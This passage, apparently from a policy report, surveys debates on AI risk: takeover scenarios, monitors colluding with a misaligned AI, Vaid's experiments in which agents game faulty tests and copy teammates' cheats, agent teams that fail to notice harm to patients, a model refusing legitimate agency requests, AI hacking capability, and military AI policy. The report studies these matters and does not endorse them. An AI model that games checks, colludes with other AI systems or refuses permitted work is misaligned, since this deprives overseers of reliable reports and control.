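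### Attackers don't have to wait

In a 2026 article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the job market slowly but was much more worried about its dangers. They separate their economic argument, which depends on how fast organisations adopt AI, from their argument about misuse. An attacker can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it, so the argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

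Economic growth at its usual rate and low unemployment are weak evidence that AI is safe. A misaligned system that had escaped its developer's control wouldn't need to wait for organisations to adopt it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue against "extraordinary" government interventions, by which they mean measures that restrict an activity before anyone has shown harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the more extraordinary it is. They think that restrictions on powerful AI would delay its spread by only a few months, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that governments would then need ever tighter controls to keep up.

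They would rather spend those months strengthening defences, but they concede that the US government has done little of this. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by decree. The case for relying on resilience is much weaker if governments don't pay for it.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of the original essay's claims, starting with its claim that adoption is slow. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. The group thinks the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

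Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the need to learn from the real world limits how fast AI can improve, as it did for self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The obstacle may be that current AI needs far more examples than people do, and researchers could overcome that.

The third dispute is about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI. The AI Futures Project answers that a concept can be useful even if its boundaries are vague. For example, size is hard to define precisely, but a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than a person. It also sees no reason to think that human ability is the limit of what is possible.

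The group agrees that monitoring and restricted access can control AI while it is roughly as capable as people. It doubts that they would stop something much more capable, just as a good password stops a petty criminal but not a determined intelligence agency. The group compares alignment to the loyalty checks that spy agencies run on their own staff in addition to using computer security.

The last two disputes are about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast speculative risks with nuclear war, but forecasts of nuclear war also differ widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent, and another quarter put it above 40 percent. The AI Futures Project also argues that if dangerous AI is decades away, people should start preparing now, as earlier generations should have done for antibiotic resistance.

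Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the group has misunderstood the disagreement. They don't think recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in institutions, laws and the time that experiments take, and a better design wouldn't remove them.

If that is right, people could keep control even if AI capabilities rose very quickly. But an AI that could persuade officials or break into their computers might get round the limits. The AI Futures Project also has the better argument about whose adoption matters, because although average adoption determines how fast the economy changes, a takeover could begin with one careless, powerful organisation.

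### How the predictions have turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. By mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models beat the median member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20 percent. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute projected that the models would match those forecasters in mid-2027. On those figures, the prediction still held, but not by a wide margin.

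Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In an experiment published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-to-one debates when it had personal information about the other person. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised to tests like this. The prediction therefore remains largely untested.

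They also expected AI to go far beyond human ability, as it has in chess, in only a few areas. Mathematics now looks like one of them. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture that had been open for decades. But nobody can check a plan for influencing a government the way a mathematician can check a proof.

Their view that researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement has aged badly, given how much of its own research Anthropic says Claude now leads.

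AI has changed the economy as a whole slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But the US defence department's rapid adoption of generative AI shows that a large and cautious institution can adopt AI quickly, at least for office work, once its leaders decide to.

### Whether AI systems check one another

If companies and governments use thousands of AI systems from several developers, a system that tried to take over might have to get past the others. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control include AI judges and simple, reliable models that supervise more capable ones.

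AI supervision works best when the supervising systems make different mistakes. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent of dangerous actions will get past all three. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5 percent will get past them, and adding more monitors of the same kind will hardly help.

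The monitors might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to stop. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which the United States and China each use a misaligned AI to defend against the other, and the two AIs make a deal. Nobody has observed anything like this between real defence systems, but researchers have tested whether bad behaviour spreads among agents.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

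Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Others worked in teams, with a shared file that showed what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat, even though it was nearly always labeled as having failed review. Even with the label, the file gave them working code to imitate. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the cheat from the file would help.

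Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater among six teammates led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating spread from a single planted cheater to 30 percent of agents after three rounds, or 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

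Using models from different developers might make cheating less likely to spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's developer doesn't reliably predict whether it will copy them. The evidence is also narrow, since about 80 percent of the agents in Vaid's count were copies of one OpenAI model and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Copying a shortcut is also very different from conspiring against people. The experiments mainly give reason to doubt that an agent that behaves well alone will behave well in a group.

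### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

A group of agents can also be less careful even when none of them is cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated only 27 of the sick patients, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

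The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.1, an older and weaker model, the gap was about 5 points. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Tests of a single agent therefore don't show how a team of the same agents will behave.

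Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap in that task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable solution was to give one agent responsibility for the whole program's safety and authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety document for the team. All the models were versions of Claude, so other developers' models may respond differently.

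The finding is still a useful warning for plans that rely on many AI systems to prevent a takeover. Each company might supervise its own part of a payments network or power grid while nobody is responsible for detecting problems that span all the parts.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that defenders, who can repair their own systems first, often gain more from AI than attackers do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute article, they cite older tools that find software flaws automatically, on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became a normal part of defence. They also acknowledge that for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

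AI's hacking ability has been growing fast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second.

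Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December 2026, AISI reported that newer OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network without help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of Irregular's hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent, but neither solved any in the most difficult category.

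AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results show how well models attack but not whether attackers or defenders would win in practice. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) says the UK government has started trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because simulations reveal a limited amount about real conditions.

Developers can help defenders by giving them access to new models before others, as Anthropic did for about four months with its Mythos models through Project Glasswing. How much this head start helps depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. Suppose a software company fixes half of its remaining flaws every month, while a hospital needs a year to fix half. After four months, the company has about 6 percent of its flaws left and the hospital has 79 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan call programmes like Glasswing important but insufficient,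 because schools, hospitals and small government agencies are often poorly defended.

A longer head start may not be available. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on hacking tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautioned that open-weight developers might take longer to match the latest jumps in capability.

Using AI to fix security flaws protects against misaligned AI as well as criminals, so giving defenders wide access to AI could make a sudden takeover harder. But to make those fixes, defenders often have to let an AI system work inside the networks they want to protect, where a misaligned system would have access without having to break in.

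### Access that is hard to take back

The same problem arises outside computer security. Companies give AI agents accounts, passwords and permission to spend money because the agents can't do much useful work without them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but expect the extra risk to discourage them. The risk seems most likely to discourage a company that would itself be harmed by a failure.

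Dependence on AI makes it harder to act on a warning. Suppose a payments company suspects that its AI system is misaligned. If the suspicion is correct and the company does nothing, it will lose $1 billion. If staff can take over the work, switching the system off costs $1 million, so the company should switch it off if it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 0.1 percent. If nobody remembers how to do the work and switching off costs $100 million, the chance would need to be above 10 percent.

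Replacing one version of a model with another is much easier, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. But a business can switch models only if it trusts the replacement. If every available model had the same dangerous tendency, the business would have to manage without AI.

People may lose the ability to do a job before AI has fully replaced them in it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies and workers have less reason to invest in a skill if they expect AI to take it over soon. A hospital might stop training people for a job while it still needed them, and then have to buy an AI system because it couldn't find staff.

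### Losing control slowly

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control permanently even if no AI system seeks power. They say that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Governments need workers to pay taxes, companies need staff and customers, and ideas survive only if the people who hold them do. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after human needs.

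In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI replaced workers, most households would lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence over what companies produce. People might still live well on investments or government payments while AI systems made most economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would be unable to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

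A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't, even if the managers of both would prefer to keep people in charge. Workers will probably compete with people who use AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues. If those people let AI shape their judgement but get more done, their work could win in the market even if it reflects human values less well.

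A critic objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the companies and the AI systems. Income that once went to workers would go to owners, and governments could tax it. Most people might lose influence, but the critic doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would let themselves lose it too, especially if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Power would then likely become extremely concentrated. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe from misalignment.

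This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people outside the small group that kept control. It also relies on governments to tax the owners and share the money. Suppose AI systems earned the 60 percent of income that now goes to workers, and people kept the other 40 percent. If the government taxed the AI systems' share at 50 percent and gave the proceeds to the public, people would receive 70 percent of all income. But Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI profits to care less about what its citizens want.

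In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit calls it a shell game when people who study the economy expect the state to solve the problem, while others expect culture to restrain the state or economic power to shape culture. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all of them assume that some other institution still depends on people.

The critic also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is well aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests that people could keep control of the things they care about without controlling AI systems. This might be true of a city where an AI runs the buses well and residents can still vote to change the routes. It would be less convincing if nobody could carry out what the residents voted for.

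Widespread use might also provoke resistance before people lose much control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' for including feedback that speeds up the loss of control but not feedback that slows it down. People organise against changes they dislike, and they can act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened, as in a bank run. Resistance could stop the loss of control, but it could also cause a sudden and serious conflict over AI while the systems were still fairly limited.

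The critic thinks work on the problem can wait mainly because a slow process gives people time to respond. This is reasonable as long as people keep the means to respond. A hospital or a bank can test how dependent it is on its AI systems by switching them off for a day and seeing what stops. It is much harder to test whether a government would still listen to citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed.

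## How military rivalry changes development and testing

Governments buy AI for their armed forces partly because they fear what rival governments will do with it. Much of what makes companies rush also applies to states, but a state may have more to lose. A government may expect to be conquered or overthrown if it loses a military contest, whereas a company that loses a race can copy the winner or sell itself, and its shareholders can buy the winner's shares.

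States also keep more secrets than companies do. OpenAI has disclosed 19 incidents in which its agents misbehaved, but armed forces can classify such incidents, which prevents outside researchers and other countries from learning from them. Customers and regulators can take a company to court, but no court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, so each has to check the other's conduct for itself.

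Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made an early version of this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He accepted that the United States had good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but argued that superiority isn't the same as security. Armed forces adopt new, complex systems that are hard to understand and that interact with one another. Danzig expected accidents, surprising side effects and sabotage, and thought the United States would sometimes lose control of what it built. Rivals would then copy the technology, often with less money for safety. Deterrence wouldn't solve this problem, because the threat of retaliation doesn't prevent accidents.

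### How much risk a government would accept

The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can represent part of the difference between companies and states. At an enmity of e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Some officials might think it is even worse, which would put e above 1. For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, the safety level is still s = μ/(2e). With μ = 2, raising e from 1 to 2 lowers the level they choose from complete safety to one half, where the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

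Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who have all worked in AI research or business, warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

A figure that high doesn't require extreme assumptions. Suppose a government assigns a loss of 100 to losing control of AI, 30 to defeat by its rival, and 0 to victory. If staying out of the race means certain defeat and joining gives it an even chance of winning, it should join as long as the risk of losing control is below about 18 percent. If it assigns 60 to defeat, the limit rises to 43 percent. It would accept still more risk if it expected its rival to build the dangerous system anyway.

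Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AGI. Either country could lose. The race could cause a war, because each side would be unsure how strong the other was and might fear a sudden shift in power. And both could lose control to the AI itself, the one danger of the three that earlier arms races didn't have.

Some people think the last danger is a reason to race harder. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on alignment. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows everyone's capability, a lead does allow more safety, but less between bitter enemies. If the lead is 0.3, measured on the same scale as safety, and enmity (e) is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without giving its rival a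 reason to overtake. If e is 1 or more, the leader can choose only 0.3.

Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before the United States finished, and that a US government might not use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### Whether China is in the same race

It isn't clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. The United States has also been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. But a government would be unlikely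 to announce a secret project, so the lack of public signs is only moderate evidence that no such project exists.

China is interested in military AI. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In October 2025, a Reuters investigation of Chinese patents, research papers and procurement records described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Such records indicate what the armed forces want, but they are weaker evidence of what troops use.

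China could therefore compete hard to put AI into its armed forces without racing to build superintelligence. If so, it might accept a shared limit on training the most capable models even if it rejected any limit on military use. The two contests aren't fully separate, though, because armed forces that rely on commercial models benefit when those models improve.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

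On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three memoranda issued that day. Together they set an agenda for moving at wartime speed, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

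Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or define alignment. The sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, so he might have meant agreement among its offices rather than the alignment of AI systems.

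The memorandum changed several procedures:

- **Testing.** Hegseth groups testing and certification with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and orders officials to eliminate the "blockers" in all of them.
- **Approval.** A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Offices are to accept one another's security approvals more quickly.
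- **New models.** The department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This is now a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.
- **Reporting.** The leading projects report every month on how fast they deploy AI and complete operational cycles. The department also measures how much people use each system and what it contributes, and decides future funding mainly on that basis.

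The unclassified text doesn't require a matching count of errors or near misses. An official who delays a model after finding a fault will therefore look worse in the monthly figures than one who puts a model into service quickly. Hegseth wants feedback from troops within days, which resembles iterative deployment and could reveal common faults early. But a department that mainly measures speed and use could easily overlook other faults for months, as OpenAI did with some of its agents.

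Thirty days is also short for a thorough test. It reportedly took twice that long to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. The department can build on the tests a developer runs before releasing a model, but those tests may not cover military tasks.

The Pentagon now has fewer people to do independent testing. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983, checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The law still requires independent tests of major weapons, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive it. But that requirement may not cover a chatbot or planning tool, whose testing would then depend more on rules that the board can waive.

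### Why armed forces want systems that obey

Military officers have good reasons to want AI they can control. A drone that doesn't turn back when ordered to endangers its own side, and commanders can't plan around systems that behave unpredictably. If armed forces will pay for AI that follows orders, their money could support alignment research.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gives this argument some support. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists robust, steerable and controllable systems among the memorandum's aims. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), explains the full standard in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. A reliable system performs as required, and a robust one keeps working in unexpected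 conditions. A steerable system follows the commander's intent, and people can regain control of a controllable one if its behaviour drifts.

NSPM-11 also moves testing into the national security agencies. Under President Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. Nguyen describes plans for independent evaluations, standard test methods and a dedicated test range. If the government pays for all this, it could discover more about how models fail in combat conditions than developers would.

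People disagree about how much the new policy differs from Biden's. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that the priority has shifted decisively from careful governance to fast adoption. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and Nguyen's co-author, finds more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. Hegseth's monthly reports on speed give some reason for that doubt.

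Making an AI system obedient also addresses only part of the risk. A system that follows orders perfectly can still help a government start a disastrous war. And a model that behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving may pass every military exercise. A government in a race is reluctant to spend the time needed to find such a model.

### Whether a contract can enforce control

NSPM-11 relies heavily on contracts. According to Nguyen, its central requirement is that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change a system in the field without the government's knowledge and approval. The main penalty is ending the contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) adds that agencies must drop companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy.

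A contract can require a developer to hand over test results, report changes and let government staff examine a model. Ordinary customers rarely have these useful powers. But a contract can't make a model controllable if the developer doesn't know how. The developer may sign in good faith and still deliver a model with a fault that neither side can detect.

Ending a contract is also a slow and fairly weak remedy. When the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products, it gave its offices 180 days to do so, although Nguyen describes the new standard as requiring a system that the government can cut off as soon as it goes wrong. Staff could switch a model off sooner in an emergency, but they would then have to work without it. Losing a contract is also a small financial threat to the largest developers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million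 over two years, or about 0.15 percent of the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

The ban on "kill switches" would stop a company from disabling a weapon during a battle, but it would also stop a developer that discovered a dangerous fault from acting alone. A developer that wanted to withdraw a military model, as OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, would first have to persuade officials, who might be in the middle of a war.

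### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The first big test of who sets the limits on military AI began before NSPM-11. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the $200 million agreement in July 2025.

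That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and Anthropic believed that existing law didn't account for what AI would make possible in surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

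On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

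Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next day his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic sued on 9 March. There were two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws that have to be challenged in different courts. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, saying it didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). That month, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports cited in Lin's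 order said the NSA and NASA had begun to use it.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier whose actions fit the legal definition, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
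| Result | Cancelled one designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the other designation, by two votes to one |

The appeals court's majority thought Hegseth's worry was reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The law covers suppliers that "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read neither word as implying bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce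 restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

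### How much power a supplier has

The government argues, in part, that the president, whom voters elect to command the armed forces, should decide how the military uses Anthropic's AI, rather than the head of the company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that an army can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

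The fear that a model might refuse to work has some basis. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But neither side in the California case disputed that once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see how the Pentagon uses it. Any tendency to refuse would therefore already be in the model when the Pentagon tested it, although the tests might miss a rare refusal.

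Anthropic therefore could not detect or stop violations of its limits. Its real power was to stop supplying new models, and that power is small if competitors will supply theirs. If each of four developers independently has a 70 percent chance of insisting on a particular limit, the chance that all four will insist is only 24 percent. A supplier has more influence while nobody can match its product, which may explain why officials kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos after calling the company a threat.

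A supplier that insists on limits can also lose a lot of business. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Its record share sale in November still went ahead, but a smaller company might not have survived the loss, and other developers will have noticed.

The two uses that Anthropic ruled out are only a small part of the danger from military AI. The larger worry is that developers have less reason to say a model isn't ready if saying so risks losing government business. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about how Claude fails, and a department that wants reliable systems needs that information.

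Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits. Limits set by Congress would answer the objection that a private company is overruling elected officials. They would also bind every supplier equally, so none would lose business by respecting them. They would do little about secrecy, because Congress can enforce a limit only if it learns how the armed forces use the models.

### Restraint through threats or agreements

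In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivalry between states could prevent a reckless race. If one state tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

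The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so a state could misjudge how close its rival was. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would stop a large project. It is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computers that seem to be doing nothing harmful, although either might if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

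Suppose a state considers its rival's dominance and a nuclear war equally bad. Bombing the rival's data centres has a 50 percent chance of preventing dominance and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The attack makes sense only if the rival would otherwise have more than a 20 percent chance of achieving dominance. The threat to attack therefore becomes believable only when the rival is fairly close to its goal. By then the rival's AI may already be hard to control, and fear of attack may have led the rival to move its data centres underground, where outsiders can learn even less about the AI's safety.

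An agreement would avoid these dangers if each side could check that the other was keeping it. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step limits the training of more capable models. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any limit on training harder to check.

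They are more hopeful about joint safety research. If both countries knew how to align a system, it would matter less which of them built superintelligence first. Some safety methods might also help a rival make its models more capable, so governments would have to choose carefully what to share. But research is easier to agree on than a limit, because a state that receives a useful safety method benefits from it even if the other side breaks every other promise.

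## AI in combat and in nuclear crises

Joint safety research requires governments to agree to it, but each country's armed forces can learn on their own from using AI in war. An enemy tries to make a system fail, so combat may reveal faults sooner than peacetime use does. Combat may also make a larger disaster more likely if armed forces rely on systems with undiscovered faults or make decisions too quickly to check them. The US and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provides the most recent large-scale evidence.

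### Maven in the war on Iran

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Palantir's Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can suggest and rank targets and help staff choose weapons, and that it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

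Accounts of AI's role in the Iran war differ. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

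A system that makes fewer mistakes per strike can still cause more mistakes in total. Suppose that without AI, planners would have struck 4,000 targets in a month and misidentified one in 1,000, or four in total. If AI halves the error rate but lets them strike 13,000 targets, they misidentify six or seven.

The speed of AI targeting didn't bring a quick victory, either. Iran was still attacking US forces almost nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If other governments make the same mistake, AI targeting could make war more likely by making it look easy to win.

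### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Iranian state media have given higher figures. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". If so, the missile hit the building planners had aimed it at, and their error was in choosing that target.

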